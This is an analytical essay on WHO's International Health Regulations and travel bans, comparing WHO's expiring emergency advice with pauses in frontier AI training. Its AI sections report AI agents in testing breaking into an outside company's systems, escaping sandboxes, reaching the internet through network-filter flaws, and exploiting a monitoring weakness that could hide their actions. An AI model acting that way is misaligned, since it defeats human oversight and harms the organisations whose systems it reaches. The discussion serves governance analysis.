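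The main weakness of the study is that 42 of the 47 states had banned imports of pork, other meat or live animals, and only six had restricted travel (China did both). A pork ban can have very few drawbacks for a government, while an entry ban strands travellers and hurts airlines and hotels, so the two kinds of ban may have different causes. The measure of health systems is also crude. When Worsnop used health spending instead, the result held for democracies, but among the less democratic states higher spending was associated with more restrictions.

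Later events support the general idea of political cover better than the part about weak health systems. The United States and Canada have excellent laboratories, yet both imposed entry bans over Ebola in 2026. In the 2015 count of Ebola bans, high-income countries had them about as often as low-income ones. But rich countries also faced public pressure. In October 2014, about 70 percent of Americans wanted tighter border measures against Ebola, according to a poll that Worsnop cites.

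Canada's government resisted such pressure for a time in early 2020, and WHO's advice gave it a reason to do so. The country's chief public health officer said that Canada had signed the Regulations and would be "called to account" if it departed from that advice, according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*, an analysis of media coverage. Some provincial premiers argued that the delay was spreading the virus. In March, Canada closed its borders to most foreigners.

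The public may not know what WHO has advised. In *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) argue that opposition parties can tell voters about the advice, but that they emphasize it or play it down depending on what helps them politically. An opposition that expects a ban to be popular has little reason to mention that WHO is against it.

### Imitation, missing sanctions and the alarm itself

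Worsnop's test is evidence against governments copying each other in 2009, but it covered only copying within a region. A government might instead follow the United States or a large trading partner on another continent. In May 2026, Bahrain and Jordan announced bans within two days of the first American order. The dates alone don't show whether they copied it or whether all three countries were reacting to the same emergency declaration and news.

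The lack of sanctions must be part of any explanation, since fewer governments would impose bans if WHO could fine them. But every state faces the same lack, and about three-quarters followed the advice in 2009, so it can't explain why only some states departed from it. The states that restricted American goods also risked trouble with the world's most powerful country, and those most dependent on it were no more cautious than the rest. This is limited evidence about sanctions, because being able to retaliate is different from having threatened to.

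Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that declaring a PHEIC may itself encourage bans if WHO does nothing to deter states from ignoring its advice. The public takes a declaration as a sign that an outbreak is dangerous, and governments respond to the public's alarm. Worsnop reports that original data from the 2014 Ebola outbreak support this argument. In *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, Worsnop and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for COVID-19, with more states imposing border restrictions around both the emergency declaration and WHO's announcement of a pandemic. But WHO makes such announcements when an outbreak is getting worse, which is when governments would close borders anyway.

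### When governments think WHO is wrong

Some governments may have considered WHO's advice carefully and rejected it, but Worsnop doubts that beliefs about the science matter much. She asks why some governments impose bans if they think bans don't work, and why so many refrain if they think bans do work. She also argues that beliefs would not explain why weak health systems matter more in stronger democracies.

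This reply is not fully convincing. Governments can disagree about the evidence, just as members of Emergency Committees do. A country that can't test for a virus also has a sound medical reason to keep it out for longer, because it needs more time to prepare. Voters may push democratic governments to take that reason more seriously, and the same statistics would then fit an honest wish to protect people.

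Honest disagreement is a better explanation for entry bans than for the pork bans, which it explains poorly because people didn't catch H1N1 from properly cooked pork. WHO's aims include limiting interference with trade and travel, so when it gives advice it weighs the harm that a ban does to the affected country. A health minister in Ottawa is responsible for Canadians and may give that harm little weight, so the minister and WHO could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about the ban. When they do disagree about the facts, it is usually about whether restrictions slow a disease enough to be worthwhile.

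The basic effect of a travel restriction is to delay the epidemic. Suppose the number of infected travellers doubles every five days as the epidemic grows at its source. If a ban stops half of them, the number getting through reaches any given level one doubling time, or five days, later than it would have without the ban. In general, a ban that stops a share *s* of infected travellers delays the epidemic by log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) doubling times.

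| Infected travellers stopped | Delay if cases double every five days |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 days |
| 90% | 17 days |
| 99% | 33 days |

A leaky ban therefore gains very little time, and even a very strict one gains only about a month. The delay is shorter for a virus that spreads faster. The calculation assumes that the disease is not yet spreading in the country that imposes the ban. Once it is, a few more infected travellers make little difference.

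Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) reached similar conclusions about COVID-19 in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus outbreak*, which modelled the closure of Wuhan in January 2020. They estimated that the closure delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but reduced cases reaching other countries by almost 80 percent until mid-February. They also found that cutting travel to and from China by 90 percent would do little to change the epidemic's course unless governments also at least halved transmission at home.

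New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens, and used a lockdown to stop the virus spreading at home. Most adults were vaccinated before the virus spread widely. But few governments could copy this, because New Zealand is a remote island country and kept its border closed for about two years. A 30-day ban is a very different measure.

These effects are hard to measure more exactly because researchers had no open countries to compare with the closed ones. *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* notes that every state introduced some kind of border measure in the first few months of 2020. The "security theatre" in its title refers to measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. The article also points out that restrictions in many past outbreaks conflicted with the scientific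 evidence of the time.

The case for honest disagreement therefore depends on the disease and the timing. A government that closed its border in February 2020 to slow a fast-spreading respiratory virus, and used the time to prepare, had a reasonable argument against WHO. The argument is weaker for a rich country far from an Ebola outbreak. Ebola spreads through direct contact with patients' body fluids, and a good hospital can usually isolate the few cases that arrive, so delaying their arrival would help little.

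WHO also argues that closing a land border can make an outbreak worse. In 2026 an official from its African office warned that bans push travellers onto informal routes, where nobody screens them or records their contacts, according to Eastleigh Voice's *WHO Africa warns against blanket travel bans, border closures in Ebola response*. The official also thought restrictions might discourage people from seeking care or reporting symptoms.

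This is plausible for Uganda and the DRC, where people can cross on foot or by boat. Uganda's threat to prosecute people who used unauthorized routes suggests its officials expected some to try. The argument applies much less to Canada or Bahrain, which travellers from the DRC can reach only by passing through an airport or another country's border controls. WHO would have a stronger case if it used the argument only for neighbours. For distant countries, Worsnop's 2017 article makes a better objection, that restrictions can keep people and supplies from reaching the outbreak and weaken economies already struggling with it.

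### The incentive to stay silent

Travel bans also affect whether governments report the next outbreak. A government that finds an unusual cluster of cases can report it and risk losing trade and tourism within days, or it can wait and hope the cluster dies out. Worsnop describes excessive bans as a commitment problem. All governments would benefit in the long run if none imposed them, because they would report outbreaks sooner. But once an outbreak starts, each has a short-term reason to close its border, so none can credibly promise the reporting country that it won't.

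A few bans are enough to create this fear. Three-quarters of states followed WHO's advice on H1N1, yet Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade in the spring of 2009 alone, according to a figure Worsnop cites. Some of that loss would have happened without any bans, because frightened customers stopped buying pork.

In the clearest case of concealment, China withheld information about the SARS outbreak in 2003, partly because it feared for its economy and foreign trade. WHO also learned of the disease from unofficial sources, and the 2005 Regulations confirmed its right to use them. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written soon after the revision, argues that this access reduces the incentive to hide an outbreak. If doctors or journalists will reveal an outbreak within a week, a government gains little by hiding it and may then face bans as well as a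 reputation for dishonesty.

The incentive remains, though. *Global Public Health Surveillance* also doubted that states would obey the new limits on restrictions any better than the old ones. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the Regulations as a bargain in which states report early and others limit their restrictions in return, and finds that this bargain broke down again in 2020. Delays in reporting the first cases in Wuhan led people to suspect that China was playing down the outbreak, and by 3 April, 96 countries had imposed border measures. The delays are weak evidence that fear of travel bans discourages reporting, because local officials may also have feared their own superiors.

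South Africa's report of the Omicron variant is a better test, because the country reported quickly and then suffered for it. On 24 November 2021, it told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with unusually many mutations. The earliest confirmed sample then known had been collected only 15 days earlier. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, and Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions the same day, and many other countries followed, although WHO had urged caution about travel measures.

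South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. Britain removed the countries from its list in mid-December and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading widely in both. The bans may have delayed its arrival by a few days, but a government can't do much in that time against a virus whose cases double every two or three days.

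The travel bans on South Africa don't seem to have discouraged it from reporting promptly the next time. In April 2022, its scientists reported two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, which later caused new waves of infection in many countries. The DRC and Uganda also reported their Ebola cases openly in 2026, after seeing what had happened to South Africa.

This is only modestly reassuring. South Africa has a strong scientific community that shares genetic data openly, so its government could hardly have kept a new variant secret. The disincentive to report should be strongest where the government controls the laboratories and the press, and if such a government hid an outbreak successfully, there would be no record of it to count. The evidence supports the claim that governments have hidden outbreaks to protect trade, but it doesn't show that the 2021 bans slowed reporting.

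### What WHO can do about an unjustified ban

WHO can do little more than make requests of a state whose measures go too far. Under Article 43, it can ask the state to explain a measure and to reconsider it. It can also name the state publicly, which was one of the hopes behind the 2005 revision, according to Worsnop. Tedros's appeals in 2026 had little visible effect on the bans already in place.

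Worsnop's theory suggests why public criticism often fails. If a ban is meant to reassure voters at home, criticism from WHO does ministers little harm and may even help them look tough. It could work better where voters trust WHO, or where an industry losing money from the ban is ready to use the criticism. Domestic pressure can also work against restrictions. Colombia considered a pork ban in 2009 but dropped it after its own pork industry objected.

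A country harmed by a ban can turn to Article 56, on disputes between states. The procedure has three stages:

1. The two states must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means.
2. If that fails, they may agree to refer it to the Director-General, who must make every effort to settle it.
3. Arbitration, which ends in a binding decision, is available only if both states have accepted it in writing.

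Every stage after negotiation therefore needs the consent of the state that imposed the ban. The article also sets no deadlines, and a typical first ban in 2026 lasted 30 days, so a government could keep negotiating until its ban expired and then declare the matter closed. As of 2024, no state had used the formal procedure.

In 2026, for example, Uganda could have asked the United States to negotiate, but any further step would have required US agreement. Uganda's own restrictions on travellers from the DRC would also have weakened its case. Even a favourable decision would probably have come after the tourist season.

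Article 56 allows states to use the dispute procedures of other organizations. A country whose pork has been banned could bring a case at the WTO, which can authorize trade retaliation. But Worsnop found that WTO members were not significantly less likely than other states to impose restrictions in 2009. A WTO case would also be much less suitable for challenging a ban on travellers.

### The implementation committee

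The 2024 amendments created the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations. Under Article 54 bis, it consists of all States Parties and must meet at least once every two years. Its work is to be "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and "non-punitive". It can help governments learn from each other and discuss what they need, but it can't rule that a state has broken the Regulations. The committee also oversees the creation of a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding, and a subcommittee gives it technical advice.

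The Director-General called the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026 in Geneva, about three months after the first Ebola bans. The committee's main task was to adopt rules for itself, the subcommittee and the financial mechanism. The draft rules would let members discuss border health arrangements, including measures that affect international traffic. Members could therefore discuss travel bans, though for "peer-learning" rather than to hear complaints.

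Some critics thought the draft gave governments too little control. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO: Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties’ Oversight*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, object that the draft did not mention oversight of WHO's own work. They point out that the chair and vice-chair would choose the subcommittee's experts with help from WHO staff. They also say that WHO had not published the information that the amended Regulations require on the availability of medical products for the 2026 Ebola epidemic. The committee could usefully ask about matters like this without punishing anyone.

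The committee might have more influence than its description suggests. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) argues that the committee's decisions could affect how states interpret and apply the Regulations, and through them EU law. The Commission had a reason to emphasize this, since the EU procedure it wanted to use requires the committee's acts to have legal effects. If the Commission is right, the committee's members could agree on what counts as a "reasonably available" alternative to an entry ban, or on how much evidence a government needs before imposing one.

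The amendments did not do this. Phelan and Gostin say they lack, among other things, clearer rules on travel restrictions that could delay reporting. An agreed interpretation would also have the least authority over the United States and Canada, two of the governments that most need persuading, because both rejected the amendments that created the committee.

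## Does the comparison with AI training pauses hold?

Few proposals for governing AI use the International Health Regulations as a model, and those that do mostly borrow the rules on reporting and joint response. The rule that WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months seems to have attracted little interest.

### What AI proposals have taken from the IHR

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) comes closest to proposing an international power to pause AI research. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. They compare how governments cooperate on nuclear safety, climate, trade, health and transport, and credit WHO with a "rapid response governance model".

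They then recommend an emergency mechanism for catastrophic AI risks, through which governments would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict the spread of the technology or halt dangerous deployments. This goes further than the IHR, under which WHO can only advise. But their description of the mechanism includes no time limit for a suspension and no procedure for renewing one. They also warn that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions, because AI's risks spread further and are harder to define.

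*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows a different part of the Regulations, the short list of diseases that a state must report after a single case. Its equivalent list for AI has three entries: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the developer loses control of a model. Any of these would require international coordination even if nobody had yet been harmed.

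They tried their full set of eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a milder alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The list is also harder to apply than WHO's, because people can disagree about whether a developer has lost control of a model, whereas a laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox.

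*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys the precedents that other writers on AI governance use. International health partnerships are one of many, along with aviation safety, climate science, particle physics, financial standards and arms control.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the US Congress to slow down the use of AI to build better AI. His proposal is the one most similar to WHO's timetable, though it doesn't seem to come from public health. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compared the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

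The upper end of that range is almost exactly WHO's three months. But Amodei's waiting period would start automatically with every new frontier model, so nobody would first have to decide that a model was dangerous. This would avoid the kind of argument that divided the COVID-19 committee in January 2020, but it would also delay harmless models.

### The 2023 call and the pauses of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories didn't act quickly.

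No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. In December, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which by its own figures beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The letter may still have helped to get governments interested in AI risk.

Developers started the pauses of 2026 themselves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had "preliminary evidence" that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored the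 work one job at a time, as each met new security controls.

For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its developer wants. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

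The next pause began about three weeks later. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a weakness in a network filter to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October but decided never to restart the run in which the incident happened.

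Over the summer, Anthropic's models escaped from badly configured security tests and reached real companies' systems. The company paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. In November it announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

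| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs to test safeguards | Ended 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Training in riskier environments | Other training | Reported to have lasted several weeks |
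| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and other public services | Ended 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | Continuing until January at the earliest |

None of these pauses would have expired by default. OpenAI restarted its work when it judged its safeguards good enough. Anthropic gave a date, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. That date is the earliest the delay could end, while WHO's advice lasts at most three months unless WHO renews it.

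The companies also kept releasing products. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### The argument for an expiring pause

The argument for applying WHO's method to AI has five premises:

1. Early evidence that a model is dangerous is incomplete but improves within months.
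2. Waiting for proof can cost more than a short halt.
3. A fixed term makes a halt easier to accept.
4. Expiry forces those who want to continue the halt to justify it again.
5. Those told to stop will comply.

The first two premises support starting a pause early, and both are fairly strong, with some conditions. The comparison with WHO is much weaker for the other premises, which concern how the pause would end and whether it would work.

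### How quickly the evidence improves

Zika is the best public health example for the first premise, because scientists confirmed its suspected link to microcephaly 59 days after WHO declared an emergency. Whether the premise holds for AI depends largely on what investigators are trying to find out.

AI developers can learn quickly whether a model can escape from its test environment. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI found and repaired these weaknesses within 11 days.

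It is much harder to learn whether a model will behave as intended in situations nobody has tested. Exame points out that a test measures behaviour only in the situations the evaluators chose. Three more months may bring better tests, but researchers don't have an equivalent of the case-control studies that linked Zika to birth defects.

An outbreak continues while WHO's temporary recommendations are in force, so the committee has more cases to study at its next meeting, whether or not anyone has planned for it. A stopped training run produces no new evidence, so unless developers or outside researchers run experiments during the pause, reviewers will know little more at the end than they did at the start.

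While its largest training run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller runs to study how models behaved and to check its safeguards. It could do this only because the pause was partial. A complete halt to training would reduce the immediate risk further, but it would also leave less evidence for deciding what to do next.

### Who holds the evidence

A virus leaves evidence in many places. Dutch laboratories, for example, found Omicron in their own samples. But most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is on its developer's computers, where outsiders can't sample it. They may not know that the model exists, or whether its training has stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins.

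The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides a small check on whether a pause is real, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the model will be safe when the pause ends.

Outside reviewers can do more. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that evaluate AI systems, reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI publicly disclosed on 23 October that it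 had resumed training 22 days earlier.

Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data and interview staff. WPXI reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the researchers thought much of the increase was due to AI itself. This evidence is useful to anyone considering a pause, and outsiders could hardly have produced it without access. But METR was invited, and a company with something to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

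A pause authority in WHO's position would therefore know less than WHO does. Without a right of access, it would rely almost entirely on information from the company whose training it might have to pause.

### The cost of waiting

The health record supports the second premise in principle, though nobody knows how many lives earlier declarations over Ebola or COVID-19 would have saved.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its legal case for early action on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. It argues that the principle is relevant to AI because the hazard is uncertain but could be irreversible. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology already contain versions of the principle, but no international court has authoritatively recognized it as a general rule of international law,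 which weakens the legal case.

Existing AI laws are often less cautious. Gomez and colleagues report that under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Under the EU's AI Act, too, developers generally have to report a serious incident only after harm has occurred. A stolen model may be copied many times before then.

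A simple calculation shows when a halt is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to serious harm, *L* the size of that harm, *r* the share of the risk that the halt removes, and *C* the cost of the halt. The halt is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the harm would be 200 times as great as the loss from pausing, and the pause would remove a tenth of the risk (*r* = 0.1). The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5 percent. If the developer fixes nothing during the pause and restarts the same run, *r* is close to zero, and even a high probability of harm doesn't justify the pause.

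The OpenAI pauses are encouraging on this point because engineers found and repaired real weaknesses. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic likewise fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests that the company used the time.

How much a halt sets a developer back is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors seem to have been less worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock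 that day.

If a less careful competitor moves ahead during the pause, the pause may reduce risk less than it seems to, or even increase it. This is a serious objection to pausing only one developer, but it is weaker when the danger comes from that developer's own systems, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether a fixed term makes a pause easier to accept

The IHR provide little evidence for the third premise. States accepted temporary recommendations in 2005, but the recommendations were also non-binding, which probably mattered more than the three-month limit. And after the polio emergency, nobody can assume that a three-month measure will end after three months.

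The 2023 letter is evidence against the premise. It asked every laboratory to pause for six months, and no leading laboratory agreed. But six months was the minimum, and no laboratory had yet had an incident like those of 2026. Laboratories might have been more receptive to a pause with a maximum length.

Amodei's position partly supports the premise. He considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he supports a waiting period of up to 90 days for one use of new models. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

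UNN attributes the difference between 14 days and 90 to pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waited 90 days alone would give up more than it would if the law required everyone to wait. This suggests that developers may care more about whether their competitors also have to stop than about whether the pause has an end date.

The power to extend a pause is also controversial. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A firm limit on renewals would partly answer this objection. WHO's rules set such a limit, but its polio recommendations have continued long past it.

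### What happens when a pause lapses

Expiry puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to keep the restrictions, though at WHO renewal has sometimes become routine. In the AI pauses of 2026, the burden fell on whoever wanted to restart, and OpenAI's work stayed stopped until someone showed that it met the new requirements. This is safer if the main danger is restarting too early. It also avoids giving the developer a reason to withhold evidence. If a regulator has to justify each renewal but the developer holds the test results, the developer can help to end the pause by disclosing as little as possible.

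But a pause that ends only when a condition is met can last as long as people disagree about the condition. Nobody can prove that an advanced model will never behave dangerously, so a cautious regulator might never allow training to resume. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with harms that are always present at a low level, which can make an alarm meaningless by keeping it on permanently. They suggest responding to abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, which might also help a regulator decide when a pause has gone on too long.

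The consequences of a lapse are also very different. When WHO's Ebola recommendations apparently lapsed for a weekend in August 2026, every government kept its own power to isolate patients or close a border. If a training pause is the only thing stopping a developer, the developer can resume training as soon as the pause lapses.

If a pause lapses and a company trains a model for two days before it has to stop again, it can usually delete the result. The effects become permanent if someone steals the weights, the developer releases them, or the model does serious harm outside the company. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached other organizations' systems while still in testing or training, which shows that some of these dangers exist before release. Even a lapse of a few days could therefore matter.

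WHO can safely let its recommendations expire automatically because it matters little whether they are in force on any particular day. An AI regulator would need a better reason than WHO's example to let training resume by default when a pause expires.

### Whether developers would comply

In its travel advice, WHO mainly asks governments far from an outbreak not to impose unnecessary restrictions, and those that depart from the advice usually restrict travel more than WHO recommends, as 58 states did during the West African Ebola epidemic. A training pause, by contrast, would require a developer to stop doing something it wants to do, so the developer would be tempted to do less than the pause requires.

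Without openly breaking the rules, a company could continue training in smaller runs, describe capabilities research as safety research, or prepare so thoroughly that it recovered most of the lost time afterwards. None of these is necessarily dishonest, and smaller experiments may be needed to make the next model safe. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's delay and will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

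These departures would also be harder to see than a travel ban. Outsiders may see that a data centre is busy, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The 2026 pauses show that developers can stop some of their work quickly, but they are weak evidence that a company would obey a pause it didn't want. OpenAI had just learned that its agents had attacked another company, so it had strong reasons to stop. It also decided what to pause and when to restart. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it judges for itself when that condition applies.

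Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, partly during Anthropic's delay. Developers face a commitment problem similar to the one governments have with travel bans, because each can gain by continuing while the others wait.

A law could solve this within one country, a power WHO doesn't have. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, thinks the US government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". There are also far fewer frontier developers than the 197 states WHO has to persuade. A regulator with inspectors and the power to impose large fines could probably get better compliance than WHO does.

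A pause in the United States couldn't bind developers abroad. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and renewing it once could use up all of a six-month lead. American developers would then have a strong argument against every renewal, even if the evidence of danger had grown since the pause began.

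## A ninety-day training pause worked through

In this hypothetical case, a country has passed a law that lets a regulator halt the training of an AI model for ninety days at a time. The law lists several danger thresholds, including the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help in at least half of all attempts. An outside evaluator working at a developer's offices tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model still in training), and the checkpoint succeeds in four out of ten attempts.

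The model has probably not crossed the threshold, but ten attempts are too few to be confident of that. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed four times or fewer in 38 percent of such tests. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the true rate is at least 50 percent is now 27 percent.

The law sets this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
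| 0 | The regulator's head orders a provisional halt |
| 5 | An expert committee confirms the halt or ends it |
| 60 | The evaluators' evidence is due |
| 90 | The committee ends the pause or renews it to day 180 |
| 180 | The committee ends the pause or renews it to day 270 |
| 270 | The regulator's power to halt this model runs out |

### Day 0: one official stops the run

The law could have let the evaluator, the regulator's head, a committee or a court start a halt. Experience at WHO suggests the regulator's head is the better choice, since WHO's worst delays came from following committees that advised waiting.

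The argument for letting a single official decide is weaker when the order is binding, as this one is. The law therefore lets the regulator's head halt training for only five days unless the committee confirms the order. A five-day halt costs the developer roughly an eighteenth as much as a ninety-day one, so weaker evidence can justify it.

An evaluator could act even faster, but evaluators depend on the developer for access, much as WHO depends on governments. They may depend on it for money too. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Washington that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* It seems better to require evaluators to report their findings and let someone else decide. Anthropic's draft would give them 72 hours to report an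 imminent threat to the Commerce Department. A country has only 24 hours to notify WHO of an outbreak, and that should be long enough for an evaluator to report a test result.

Leaving the decision to a court would protect the developer most but take the longest. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Four successes in ten tests would fall far short of proving such a threat. The regulator would have to wait for better evidence, and the developer might finish training the model in the meantime.

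The order should cover no more than necessary, a principle WHO is also meant to consider under Article 17 of the Regulations. In this hypothetical case, the developer must stop training the model and stop using it to develop others. It may still serve its customers, fix security flaws and let evaluators test the saved checkpoint. Testing is the most important exception because the committee will need the results.

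A narrow order also burdens developers less, though it achieves less. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of making developers wait before using each new AI model in their own research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The developer in the invented case could also keep using its previous model.

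### Day 5: the committee meets

The committee has fifteen members. At WHO, the Director-General chooses the experts who advise on his decisions. Here the committee can overrule the regulator's head, so someone else, perhaps the legislature, should appoint it. The regulator publishes the members' names and financial interests before the meeting, which avoids the suspicion that surrounded the secret H1N1 committee. The developer can present its case but then has to leave the room. The members vote, and the regulator publishes the count.

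On day 5 the committee has to decide only whether the evaluator ran the test properly and whether there is a realistic chance that the model has crossed the threshold. It doesn't consider the developer's share price or what competitors might do. The 2019 Ebola committee shows how worries about side effects can take over a discussion meant to be about danger. Someone has to weigh those side effects, but the legislature can do much of that when it chooses the thresholds, and the committee can do the rest on day 90, with better evidence.

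"A realistic chance" needs a number, and the International Health Regulations never gave WHO's committees one. The invented law sets it at one in ten. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but members who have to write down a figure can compare it with the figure in the last case. A more-likely-than-not test would be much too strict here, because it would end the halt on day 5, when there was still a 27 percent chance that the model was over the line.

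### Day 60: the evidence is due

The evaluators repeat the test with 200 attempts across many networks, because 200 attempts on one network might show only that the network was weak. If the model succeeded 80 times, its true success rate would almost certainly be below half, between 33 and 47 percent. If it succeeded 120 times, the rate would be between 53 and 67 percent, and the finding would be right.

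Suppose the model succeeds 104 times. Together with the first ten attempts, that raises the chance that it has crossed the threshold to about 66 percent. If the true success rate is 52 percent, the evaluators would need about 2,400 attempts to show with the usual 95 percent confidence that it is above half, which would be a poor use of their time. A model that succeeds 49 percent of the time is about as dangerous as one that succeeds 51 percent, so a committee with a result this close should focus on the consequences.

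It is hard to say in general how long a serious evaluation takes. A draft US executive order in May 2026 would reportedly have given the government access to new frontier models 90 days before release, while some companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The order President Trump signed in June allowed 30 days for a preliminary review, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). These figures came out of negotiations, so they don't show how long evaluators need.

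Past cases vary just as widely. OpenAI's repairs in September 2026 took 11 days. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and changes.

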